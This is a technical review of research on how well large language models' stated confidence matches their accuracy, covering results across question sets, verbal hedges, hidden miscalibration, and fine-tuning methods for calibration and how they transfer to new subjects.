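In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, five of them marketed as reasoning models, on six question sets. They registered their analysis plan in advance, which limits selective reporting. Across all questions, the models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time.

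Results differ widely between the sets, which the overall figure does not show. The table gives the plain average of the 11 models on each set, and its last column uses unrounded figures.

| Question set | Task | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test | 58.6% | 84.0% | +25.5 |
| HaluEval | Rating ready-made answers, about half of them false | 52.1% | 68.9% | +16.8 |
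| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 82.0% | 92.4% | +10.5 |
| LifeEval | Guessing a person's age at death | 53.4% | 60.6% | +7.2 |
| SciQ | Multiple-choice science | 96.2% | 91.0% | −5.2 |
| SAT-EN | Multiple-choice reading comprehension | 94.4% | 82.0% | −12.4 |

The models were overconfident on the four sets with lower accuracy and underconfident on the two easiest. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. The simplest explanation is statistical. Difficulty affects accuracy directly, but it affects confidence only through the model's imperfect estimate of how hard the question is. Confidence therefore varies less than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones.

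What counts as hard depends on the model. On the logic puzzles, seven models got fewer than half right and the other four got more than 95%. GPT-4o was right 36% of the time with an average confidence of 86%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 97% of the time and stated 97%, while OpenAI's o3 had the same accuracy and stated only 82%. Calling a model "overconfident on logic" is therefore risky even when it's true, because a better model can be underconfident on the same questions. (The set is also small. Only 86 of its 230 questions survived the rule that every model's reply had to be usable.)

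Question sets differ in subject, format and difficulty at once, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and the age they have already reached. The model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Life tables from the US Social Security Administration supply the true probability. For a guess of k and a margin of r years, it is

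p = Σᵢ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance of surviving to age i, given the age already reached, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches age i dies at that age. Nobody has to wait for an outcome, and a wider margin makes the question easier without changing what it is about.

With a margin of 1 year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Stated confidence did respond to difficulty, but only a little over half as much as it should have, rising by 46 percentage points while the true probability rose by 82.

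The error went from 25 points too high to 12 points too low without any change of subject. This covers nearly the whole range of errors in the table above, from +25 to −12. Difficulty alone can produce differences as large as those between logic puzzles and reading comprehension.

Michael and colleagues measured how steeply each model's overconfidence rose with difficulty, defined as 1 minus the best achievable probability of a correct guess, and the slopes varied a lot. A model whose confidence did not change with difficulty would have a slope of about 1. Claude Haiku 3 had a slope of 0.996. The reasoning models averaged 0.168 and the others 0.732. However, some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. An automated judge found strong signs of this in over 70% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in half of o3's. The hard-easy effect persisted when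 the researchers kept only responses with no such signs, but that left each of these three models with 45 questions or fewer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 is better evidence that reasoning models adjust more for difficulty, because its responses showed almost no signs of memorized tables and its slope was still only 0.18.

### Trivia, medicine and competition mathematics

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three benchmarks, using one prompt that asked for both an answer and a confidence. SimpleQA has short factual questions chosen to expose gaps in knowledge, MedQA has multiple-choice medical exam questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition. The expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 49.0% to 84.2% on SimpleQA, from 2.6% to 14.2% on MedQA and from 5.9% to 84.7% on AIME. The table below covers four of the models, with accuracy followed by ECE in each cell.

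| Model | SimpleQA | MedQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.9% / 52.7% | 92.1% / 2.6% | 66.7% / 17.6% |
| GPT-4o | 21.4% / 70.5% | 91.3% / 3.5% | 11.7% / 73.8% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 12.0% / 58.5% | 91.0% / 2.6% | 75.0% / 7.2% |
| Phi-4 | 8.5% / 84.1% | 80.8% / 14.2% | 15.0% / 84.7% |

Someone who tested GPT-4o on medicine would have found an ECE of 3.5% and might reasonably have trusted its numbers. On obscure facts its error was twenty times as large. Most of that follows from the fall in accuracy. The models with good calibration on AIME are the ones that can solve AIME problems. (The competition has few problems, and the reported margins on its ECE run from 6 to 12 points.)

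Accuracy doesn't explain all of the variation, however. GPT-4o and GPT-oss-120b had almost identical results on MedQA. On SimpleQA, GPT-oss-120b knew fewer of the answers but had the lower ECE, so it must have lowered its confidence more. Because ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, GPT-oss-120b's average confidence can't have been above 70.5% on SimpleQA (12.0 plus 58.5) or below 88.4% on MedQA (91.0 minus 2.6). Its confidence therefore fell by at least 18 points while its accuracy fell by 79, an adjustment in the right direction but far too small. GPT-4o's average confidence on SimpleQA was probably close to its upper bound of 92%, about what it stated on medicine. A user could not have predicted from the medical results which model would adjust more.

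Wu and colleagues also introduced a score, BAS, for how useful the confidences are in deciding when to answer. It uses the familiar payoffs for a user with answering threshold t, who gains 1 for a right answer and loses t/(1 − t) for a wrong one. Different users have different thresholds, so BAS averages the payoff over all values of t from 0 to 1. A user acts on an answer with stated confidence s only if t is below s, and the average works out to

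s, if the answer is right

s + ln(1 − s), if it is wrong

A wrong answer scores −0.32 at a stated confidence of 0.6, −1.40 at 0.9 and −3.62 at 0.99. The expected score is s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s), where s is the stated confidence and p is the true probability of being right. It is highest when s equals p, so a model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Abstaining on everything scores 0.

All 12 models had a BAS above 0 on MedQA and below 0 on SimpleQA. On SimpleQA, users who followed the stated confidences would on average have done worse than users who ignored the models. The size of the loss depends on the most confident mistakes, which ECE only partly reflects. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral's medium model had almost the same ECE on SimpleQA (68.1% and 68.8%) and ranked their answers about equally well, but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26, because Llama gave more of its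 wrong answers a confidence close to 100%.

### Questions that look unanswerable

Some hard questions don't make models overconfident. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an exception in *Confidence Bench*, a private test of 200 four-option multiple-choice questions. The questions are divided equally among spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic, particular words from well-known texts, and facts that a model has no way of knowing, such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on April 1, 2026.

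Over the whole test, the Brier scores of 15 models ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and five models did worse. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Nearly all the models were accurate and well calibrated on the arithmetic questions. Flash-Lite was badly overconfident on the spatial and word questions.

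On the unknowable questions, though, the stronger models mostly stated about 25% and were underconfident. Their guesses were right more than a quarter of the time, presumably because some options were likelier than others. Even Flash-Lite was slightly underconfident. It is clear from a question about a kiosk on a given day that nobody would have written the answer down, whereas a SimpleQA question looks like any other factual question, and the model has to detect that it lacks this particular fact. Low confidence on unknowable questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will lower its confidence on SimpleQA questions.

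The models fell back on 25 partly because the prompt had told them that it means "guessing randomly among the 4 options". On the word questions, many replies from OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models were refusals, mostly on copyright grounds. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess at 25%, so a model's calibration score on those questions partly reflects its policy on quoting books.

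### Confidence in words

Confidence stated in words might transfer across subjects better than confidence stated in numbers. A model that says "fairly certain" may not mean what a reader would mean by it, but if answers given with that phrase were equally accurate in every subject, a user could learn that accuracy once and apply it anywhere. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models and seven datasets, including yes-or-no trivia, school mathematics, medical exams and legal rulings.

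They defined the confidence of a marker as the accuracy of the answers that contain it. For example, if a model's "fairly certain" answers are right 85% of the time on a dataset's training questions, the phrase counts as 0.85. When they applied these values to test questions, the average ECE was 8.2% for questions from the same dataset and 17.7% for questions from another. When the models stated their confidence as numbers, the average ECE was 16.6%.

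The comparison of 8.2% with 16.6% favors the markers, because the researchers fitted them to graded answers from the same dataset and left the numbers unadjusted. Markers fitted to a different dataset make for a fairer comparison, since a user with a new subject would have no graded answers from it. In that comparison, markers and numbers are about equally poorly calibrated, with the numbers slightly better for six of the seven models. GPT-4o's unadjusted numbers had an ECE of 7.6%, lower than the 8.6% for markers fitted to the same dataset.

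The ranking of markers by accuracy also carried over poorly between datasets. "Fairly certain" answers could be right more often than "probably" answers on one dataset but not on the next. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 21%, where 100% means an identical order, and the best model reached 37%. Chance could explain some of this inconsistency, because markers were included with as few as ten occurrences. But the average was still 21% when Liu and colleagues required 100 occurrences, enough to estimate a marker's accuracy to within about 5 points. A marker's accuracy on a dataset correlated at 76% with the model's overall accuracy there, so "fairly certain" meant roughly that an answer was as likely to be right as the model's answers on that dataset usually were.

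This test may use the wrong standard, because a marker such as "fairly certain" could always express the same internal confidence even if that confidence is inaccurate on some datasets. Liu and Cohan (2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* They sampled extra answers to each question and defined a model's internal confidence in a sentence as the share of those answers that didn't contradict it. A marker's value was the average internal confidence of the sentences that contained it, regardless of whether the answers were correct.

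Markers shifted by this standard too. When Liu and Cohan used a marker's value to predict the internal confidence of new sentences, the average error over the 13 models was about 0.12 within a dataset and 0.20 across datasets. Two recent models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had much lower errors across datasets, at 0.13 and 0.12. But their markers also differed least from one another, so the meanings could hardly shift and a reader would learn very little from the model's choice of marker.

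The two studies largely agree on rank order, although their correlations differ widely. In the later one, 11 of the 13 models had a rank correlation of at least 0.68 across datasets, compared with an average of 0.21 in the earlier one. Most of the difference probably comes from how they treated answers without hedges. Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a marker, and it ranked near the top nearly everywhere. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It also fell for two of the other three models excerpted in the main paper, but stayed high for Qwen3-1.7B. On a new subject, a user can expect a hedged answer to be less reliable than an unhedged one, but can't infer much from which hedge the model chose.

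Agreement among samples is an imperfect measure of internal confidence, but the result still rules out the most charitable explanation of the earlier one, which is that the phrases consistently report a confidence that happens to be wrong.

### How much of the difference is difficulty

LifeEval shows that difficulty can produce errors as large as those between subjects. Difficulty may even produce nearly all of the errors between subjects, in which case "varies by subject" is a misleading way to say "varies by accuracy". Yang and colleagues raise the same objection to comparisons between models, arguing that much of a strong model's apparent skill at judging itself comes from making fewer mistakes. In their data, the more two models differed in accuracy, the more they differed in ECE (a correlation of −0.67 over 40 comparisons).

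One proposed way to hold accuracy fixed when comparing two models' calibration is to keep only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps every answer but changes the weights. If model A has accuracy a and model B has a lower accuracy b, each right answer from A gets a weight of b/a and each wrong one gets (1 − b)/(1 − a), so that A's weighted accuracy equals b. After such corrections, the model with the better raw calibration score was often the worse calibrated of the two. This happened 265 times across the datasets, metrics and ways of eliciting confidence studied.

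Only the second method can compare two subjects, because they have no questions in common. In the earlier example, one model had an accuracy of 75% on subject A and 45% on subject B, with an ECE of 0 on A and 0.30 on B. Giving A's right answers a weight of 0.6 and its wrong answers a weight of 2.2 lowers its accuracy to 45% and raises its ECE to 0.26, which removes nearly all of the difference in ECE. Most of that difference therefore came from the model having more wrong answers in B, since its stated confidence was much the same for right answers in both subjects and only slightly higher for wrong answers in B.

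This correction can mislead. A perfectly calibrated forecaster might state 75% confidence for every answer on subject A and 45% for every answer on subject B, and be right exactly that often. Reweighting A to 45% accuracy gives this forecaster an ECE of 0.30 on A, although its original confidence was correct. Calibration requires lower confidence on harder subjects, but the method treats that as a difference to explain. The correction also doesn't help a user who sees 90% confidence on a subject B answer when such answers are right 60% of the time, whether the cause is the subject itself or its difficulty.

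The effect of subject on confidence is easier to isolate when two subjects have the same question format and nearly the same accuracy, and SciQ (science) and SAT-EN (reading comprehension) come close to this. Michael and colleagues used almost the same prompt for both, asking for a probability for each of four options. Accuracy averaged 96.2% on SciQ and 94.4% on SAT-EN, but confidence averaged 91.0% and 82.0%. All 11 models were less confident on SAT-EN, including four that were more accurate on it. One of those four, Claude Sonnet 4, had 96.9% accuracy and 91.7% confidence on SciQ, and 98.8% accuracy and 82.6% confidence on SAT-EN.

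So subject, or at least the kind of task, matters even when difficulty doesn't differ. The reason is uncertain. Several options in a reading question can look defensible, and models may spread their probability among them. SciQ's answers may also have been in the models' training data, which could raise confidence further when accuracy is already near its maximum. The effect averages about 9 points, considerably smaller than the effect of difficulty in LifeEval, and is based on only 173 reading questions.

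### How much is the way of asking

Differences in how confidence is measured can also look like differences between subjects. The six question sets in the table at the start of this section didn't all use the same prompt. For BoolQ, the models gave one confidence for their answer, while for the multiple-choice sets they divided 100% among the options. That may be part of why they were more confident on BoolQ than on SAT-EN, even though they were right more often on SAT-EN. For HaluEval, the prompt presented a ready-made answer as the model's own and asked for a confidence without any reasoning first.

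Kim and Kang show that the wording of a ready-made answer strongly affects how much confidence models state in it. TriviaQA lists several accepted forms of each answer, and average stated confidence was 0.114 higher when models were given the main form instead of the first listed alternative. The main form was much more often the one the models would have written themselves. The difference in confidence between the main form and a plausible wrong answer was only 0.056. On a subject with unusual names or notation, a model could therefore state low confidence in a correct answer simply because it would have worded the answer differently.

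The grading rule also affects how overconfident a model appears. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule for marking answers with an exact match, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average across the 15 combinations of model and dataset they compared. Stated confidence was above accuracy in all 15, so the stricter rule increased apparent overconfidence by the same amount, even though the answers were unchanged. Exact matching lowers measured accuracy less in subjects with short, standard answers than in subjects whose answers have many correct forms. Changing the formula for estimating ECE had little effect, moving the gap between stated confidence and token probability by less than 0.03.

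The prompt can matter more than any of these. Wu and colleagues asked five models for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and used the one rated most probable, instead of asking for one answer and its confidence. On SimpleQA, this raised Llama 3.3 70B's BAS from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o-mini's from −3.86 to −0.42, with little change in accuracy. Naming alternatives seems to make a model give its top answer a lower probability. Every model still scored below 0, so the confidences were still not useful for deciding when to answer.

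These effects cast less doubt on differences within one study than on comparisons between studies. When asked for its confidence in the same way, GPT-4o had an ECE of 3.5% on medical questions and 70.5% on questions about obscure facts. The medical questions were surely made easier by having answer options, which the factual ones lacked, but that is still a difference in difficulty.

### Errors that cancel inside an average

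The results so far all compare one dataset with another, but overconfidence and underconfidence within a dataset can cancel out in its average. Overconfidence on LifeEval averaged only 7 points, ranging from 25 at the narrowest margin to −12 (underconfidence) at the widest. The researchers knew which LifeEval questions were hard, but most datasets have no labels that match the model's errors.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, developed a method for finding such groups without labels. For each answer, they subtract the stated confidence from the outcome (y − p). Even a well-calibrated 70% answer is sometimes wrong, so they average these differences over similar questions. A clearly negative average means that the model is overconfident on questions of that kind. To determine which questions are similar, which is the difficult part, they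 train a small network to place the questions in a space where the local averages are as far from zero as possible, with a penalty for leaving a question with too few neighbors. Without the penalty, the network could isolate every question, and chance differences would look like a pattern.

The method was first tested on artificial data with three clusters of inputs. Confidence was too high in one cluster, too low in another and accurate in the third. A standard plot of confidence against accuracy showed nearly perfect calibration because the errors canceled out, but the method recovered them with a correlation of 0.95. It was then applied to 12 language models on four benchmarks. Some combinations of model and benchmark had much the same error throughout, while others had distinct regions of overconfidence and underconfidence. Where the regions differed, correcting confidence separately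 in each one reduced errors that remained after a single correction for the whole benchmark.

The regions could also be formats or levels of difficulty, and the hard-easy effect would be enough to create them. Whatever they are, they limit what anyone can conclude from a good average. A model with a low ECE on a broad exam may be overconfident on its law questions and underconfident on its biology questions, so a user who asks only about law would still get overconfident answers. Liu and colleagues saw something similar with markers. Even within a single dataset, a marker's accuracy on the training questions predicted its accuracy on the test questions less well when the dataset mixed many subjects, as MMLU does.

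## Supervised training to state a confidence, tested on new subjects

Without this training, models lower their stated confidence too little on hard questions. Supervised fine-tuning is meant to correct this by training a model on its own answers, each followed by a better-calibrated confidence level. It works very well on questions like the training examples. On a new subject, a lower expected calibration error (ECE) can mean that the model has learned to detect its likely mistakes, or only that it now states lower confidence everywhere, which reduces ECE on any subject where it used to be overconfident.

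### Making the training examples

Nobody can look up the right confidence for an answer, so researchers have to construct it. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, did this for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in four steps:

1. They asked the model each question ten times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary.
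2. They measured agreement, s, as the share of the ten answers that matched the most common one. For short-answer questions, another model first grouped answers with the same meaning.
3. They looked up a(s), the accuracy of the most common answer over all questions in the dataset with that level of agreement. On MMLU-Pro, a set of expert-level multiple-choice questions, agreement of 8 out of 10 might correspond to an accuracy of only 0.35.
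4. They fine-tuned the model to write its most common answer followed by the confidence a(s) + ε, where ε is a random number between −0.05 and 0.05. The noise discourages the model from memorizing the few possible values.

After training, the model states a confidence with a single answer, so it no longer needs ten samples. The procedure uses correctness only in the third step, and only as averages, so whether the model got a particular question right has almost no effect on the confidence it learns to state for that question.

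Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Distillation*, used much the same method with 100 samples per question and five phrases, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence". They note that training on wrong answers labeled with low confidence teaches a model when to be unsure, but also teaches it to give wrong answers. Llama 3.2 3B got 53.2% of MMLU questions right after this training, compared with 61.3% when they only prompted it for a confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) avoids this problem by training on the stated confidence in every response, but on the reasoning and answer only in correct responses.

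### The first test, on arithmetic

Lin and colleagues had already tested in 2022 whether a model trained to state its confidence stays calibrated on new types of questions. They trained GPT-3 to match a cruder target, its accuracy on each type of arithmetic question. A correct answer such as "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore be assigned a low confidence because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

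GPT-3 was trained to state its confidence on about 10,000 addition and subtraction examples. The baseline was a constant, the single confidence that scored best on the training questions. On easier questions with several correct answers, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.220, against 0.341 for the constant (lower is better). It was still underconfident there, but its stated confidence was about 15 points or more above the constant. On multiplication and division, training gave no improvement over the constant (0.155 against 0.153), and GPT-3's untrained token probabilities did better than both, at 0.104.

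Lin and colleagues also checked whether simple signs of difficulty could explain the transfer, by fitting a regression to the number of digits, the operation and the number format. On the questions with several answers, the trained model and the regression had almost the same Brier score, 0.290 and 0.297, though the paper gives a different score for the trained model elsewhere. On multiplication and division the trained model was clearly better, at 0.127 against 0.177. GPT-3 had probably learned more than to distrust long numbers, but its margin over the regression depends on the test.

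Putting 50 examples in the prompt worked almost as well as fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-3 already had the relevant information and only had to learn to express it, since 50 examples are unlikely to teach it which of the many kinds of question are hard.

### Medicine, law and common misconceptions

Lin and colleagues used only arithmetic questions. Steyvers and colleagues trained models on MMLU-Pro, GSM8K (grade-school math problems) and TriviaQA (trivia), then tested them on questions about medicine, law and misconceptions.

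Within the training subjects, the improvement was large. After training on GSM8K, GPT-4.1-mini's ECE on new GSM8K questions fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The starting ECE is somewhat inflated, because Steyvers and colleagues had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed. This left an accuracy of 21%, compared with 46% on the full set, where the same average confidence would have given an ECE of about 0.50. (Even 46% is low for this model. The required output was a bare integer, which presumably left no room for working.)

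The next table shows results on the three new subjects, with AUROC then ECE in each cell. "Rating" means training to state a confidence in one answer, using all three training subjects. "Rating and comparing" adds training to choose which of two questions the model is more likely to get right.

| Model and test | Before | After rating | After rating and comparing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
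| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench (law) | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.66 / 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, MetaMedQA | 0.54 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.09 | 0.75 / 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, LegalBench | 0.60 / 0.34 | 0.64 / 0.08 | 0.71 / 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, TruthfulQA | 0.66 / 0.08 | 0.67 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.18 |

Calibration improved on medicine and law, where both models had been very overconfident, and got worse on TruthfulQA, where their confidence had been nearly right. The paper doesn't mark the declines on TruthfulQA as statistically significant, but both models show them. The models had probably learned to state low confidence, which made them underconfident on TruthfulQA, as GPT-3 was on Lin and colleagues' easier questions. Judging by the matching test sets, GPT-4.1-mini was right on only about 30% of its training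 questions, compared with 81% of the TruthfulQA questions, which had just two options.

A general reduction in confidence can account for much of an ECE improvement. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K, lowering its ECE on that dataset from 0.207 to 0.057. With randomly assigned confidence labels, the ECE was only about 0.05 higher than with the real labels. Roughly two thirds of the improvement therefore required no information about which questions the model could answer.

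AUROC is better evidence of transfer because lowering all stated confidences by the same amount doesn't affect it. After rating training, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by 0.04 to 0.06 on the three new subjects, though the increase on LegalBench was not statistically significant. Llama's rose from 0.54 to 0.71 on medicine but little elsewhere. So the models learned something about their own mistakes that applies to new subjects, but GPT-4.1-mini's gains were modest and much smaller than its 0.23 gain on GSM8K.

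### Training on one subject or three

Steyvers and colleagues also trained on one subject at a time and tested on the others. These are GPT-4.1-mini's results, again with AUROC followed by ECE.

| Training | Tested on MMLU-Pro | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 / 0.61 | 0.53 / 0.75 | 0.75 / 0.41 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.68 / 0.05 | 0.61 / 0.16 | 0.78 / 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 / 0.08 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.71 / 0.10 |
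| TriviaQA | 0.55 / 0.20 | 0.63 / 0.38 | 0.83 / 0.08 |
| All three | 0.67 / 0.04 | 0.77 / 0.06 | 0.86 / 0.08 |

The model trained on all three subjects did about as well on each as a model trained on that subject alone. Training on one subject lowered ECE on another in all six cases, but raised AUROC significantly in only three. For Llama, ECE also fell in all six cases, and AUROC rose significantly in two.

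The worst case was training on trivia and testing on math. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6%, although the training was supposed to change only its confidence. Its ECE was 0.38, which means its average confidence was at most 44%. That is close to its 49% accuracy on trivia, so it seems to have kept stating confidence suited to trivia. Llama's accuracy barely changed in the same test, and its AUROC went from 0.62 to 0.60.

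Steyvers and colleagues conclude that training on several subjects transfers better than training on one. That is plausible, but their experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of subjects. They tested the three-subject model on medicine, law and misconceptions, and the single-subject models on each other's subjects. The three-subject model also had 4,800 training examples, compared with 2,000 each for the models trained on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K and 800 for the one trained on TriviaQA. The improvement in P(IK) on unseen math problems after broader training is somewhat better evidence, because both versions of that predictor were tested on the same problems.

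### Rating one answer and comparing two

A model seems to need the same knowledge to choose which of two questions it is more likely to get right as to rate its confidence in each answer, since it could choose by comparing the two ratings. Steyvers and colleagues trained models to make such choices, treating the question with more agreement among its sampled answers as the correct choice. The training also improved choices on new subjects. On pairs of medical questions where GPT-4.1-mini got one right and one wrong, it picked the one it got right 66% of the time before training and 80% after.

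Training on comparisons did not improve ratings. GPT-4.1-mini's rating AUROC on the three new subjects stayed the same or fell slightly. This lack of any gain in ranking is more surprising than a failure to correct the level of the ratings would be, because the training never shows the model a number. Training on ratings mostly failed to improve comparisons too. The one clear exception was the medical pairs, where the share of correct choices rose from 66% to 74%.

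Steyvers and colleagues infer that the model learns the two tasks as separate routines, with no single measure of uncertainty behind both. A simpler explanation may be that the model rates its confidence after writing an answer, but in the comparison task it chooses before answering either question. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B seems to evaluate its answer right after finishing it. A model trained on ratings could learn to report that evaluation, which doesn't exist yet when it compares the questions. Having the model answer both questions before choosing would test this.

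Changing how the model writes its rating does much less damage. *ConfTuner* trained three models to state percentages, then asked them for "high", "medium" or "low" instead. Their average AUROC over five datasets was 0.63 to 0.66, compared with 0.52 to 0.57 for the same models without this training, using the same words.

Training on both rating and comparison gave the best results on most new subjects. Across the three new datasets combined, GPT-4.1-mini's rating AUROC was 0.73 after rating training alone and 0.76 after training on both tasks. Llama's rose from 0.70 to 0.74, although it fell on TruthfulQA. In comparisons across the same datasets, GPT-4.1-mini chose the question with the higher agreement 67% of the time after comparison training alone and 73% after training on both, while Llama fell from 69% to 66%. The combined training presumably also used more examples, which could explain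 part of the gain.

### Errors that a model repeats

A target based on agreement is the same whether the model consistently gives the right answer or consistently gives the same wrong one. Suppose all ten samples agree on each of 100 questions, and the shared answer is right on 70 of them. Every question gets a target of about 0.7, including the 30 the model answers wrongly. If the model has some internal sign that those 30 are different, this training doesn't teach the model to use it.

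GPT-4.1-mini's trained ratings did roughly as well as the agreement they came from. On the test questions, the ratings trained on each subject had an AUROC of 0.68 on MMLU-Pro, 0.76 on GSM8K and 0.83 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.71, 0.80 and 0.79 for agreement. The trivia ratings did better than agreement, perhaps because ten samples give a noisy measure and training averages out some of the noise.

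One would expect a model to repeat errors that are common misconceptions, and the TruthfulQA comparisons are consistent with this. After comparison training, GPT-4.1-mini picked the question with the higher agreement 68% of the time, but the one it answered correctly only 56% of the time. On medicine, the figures were 75% and 80%. The two measures use different pairs of questions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

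Agreement also matches accuracy more closely in some subjects than in others. When GPT-4.1-mini's agreement was used directly as a confidence, its ECE was 0.29 on the full MMLU-Pro and 0.08 on the full TriviaQA. The third step of the procedure corrects for this where graded answers exist, but a new subject may need a different correction. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports a similar problem when moving from mathematics to factual questions. Agreement still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.739, but its ECE rose to 0.322.

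*ConfTuner* removes agreement from the targets altogether. It trains on one graded answer per question, with outcome y. The loss is the Brier score averaged over the probabilities qᵢ of writing each confidence i from 0 to N, where N = 100 for percentages:

ℓ(q, y) = Σᵢ qᵢ × (y − i/N)²

If the true chance of a right answer is η, the expected loss works out to

Σᵢ qᵢ × (η − i/N)² + η(1 − η)

The last term doesn't depend on what the model states, so the loss is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to η. Damani and colleagues' method, RLCR, uses the Brier score as a reward in reinforcement learning, whereas *ConfTuner* trains on it directly. Ordinary fine-tuning on a target of 80 would count "79" and "5" as equally wrong, but this loss depends on how far off the number is. In the example of 100 unanimous answers, it also rewards the model for stating less than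 0.7 on the 30 wrong ones, provided it can tell them from the right ones.

*ConfTuner* trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 HotpotQA questions, which usually require combining several facts, and tested the models on four other datasets. The table shows ECE before and after training.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training subject) | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.68 → 0.10 |
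| GSM8K | 0.19 → 0.13 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 0.29 → 0.21 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 → 0.04 | 0.43 → 0.35 | 0.37 → 0.17 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.18 | 0.28 → 0.18 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 → 0.20 | 0.48 → 0.35 | 0.57 → 0.27 |

AUROC also rose in all 12 out-of-domain tests, by 0.002 to 0.23. Qwen's ECE of 0.42 on HotpotQA doesn't contradict the proof, which concerns the lowest possible loss, because training may not reach that loss. On TruthfulQA, ECE fell for all three models but rose for both of Steyvers and colleagues' models. The small models were badly overconfident on TruthfulQA before training, so stating lower confidence lowered their ECE.

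For comparison, *ConfTuner* trained the same models with SaySelf, an earlier method that takes its confidence targets from agreement among samples. Over the four new datasets, average ECE was 0.31 before training, 0.30 after SaySelf and 0.20 after *ConfTuner*. This favors grading the answers over using agreement, but SaySelf differs in other ways, such as training models to write out reasons for their confidence and using agreement as a confidence without the correction in Steyvers and colleagues' third step.

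Jang and colleagues kept the ten samples but compared each one with the correct answer, so an error the model repeats in every sample gets a confidence of 0. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B's ECE fell from 0.473 to 0.178 on MATH-500, a set of harder math problems, and from 0.225 to 0.065 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Its AUROC rose from 0.50 to 0.63 on MATH-500 and from 0.54 to 0.73 on ARC-Challenge. For Qwen2.5 1.5B on MATH-500, ECE fell from 0.379 to 0.259 while AUROC stayed at 0.60, so nearly all the benefit was in the overall level of confidence rather than in how well it separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

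Although this training applied only to the stated confidence, it also changed how the models reasoned. On GSM8K, Llama checked its own work in 20% of its responses, up from less than 1.5%, and it went on to state low confidence in most of those responses. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 41.2% to 56.6%, which alone could account for about half of the fall in ECE on that benchmark.

### Reasoning tasks and retrieval tasks

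*Confidence is Not Universal*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports a limit on transfer that more training data might not remove. It divides tasks into two families, one that depends mainly on reasoning and one that depends on retrieving and copying information. Training a model's stated confidence on some tasks in a family helped on others in it. But training on retrieval tasks did not transfer to reasoning tasks, and training across the families worsened both calibration and accuracy. Within the reasoning family, the paper also reports the self-checking that Jang and colleagues saw.

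The paper's explanation is that confidence means something different in each family. The uncertainty may be about whether the model found the right sentence when it copies a date from a long document, or about a step when it solves an equation. The paper therefore splits confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about where the evidence is. With that split, supervised fine-tuning transferred between the families again.

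This result is mostly compatible with the conclusion of Steyvers and colleagues that supervised training of confidence can transfer across subjects, though the two appear to conflict. Medicine and law are different subjects from trivia and mathematics, but a new subject can still belong to the same family. Steyvers and colleagues also trained their main models on a mixture of exam questions, math and trivia, so those models' results don't show how well training on one family transfers to the other.

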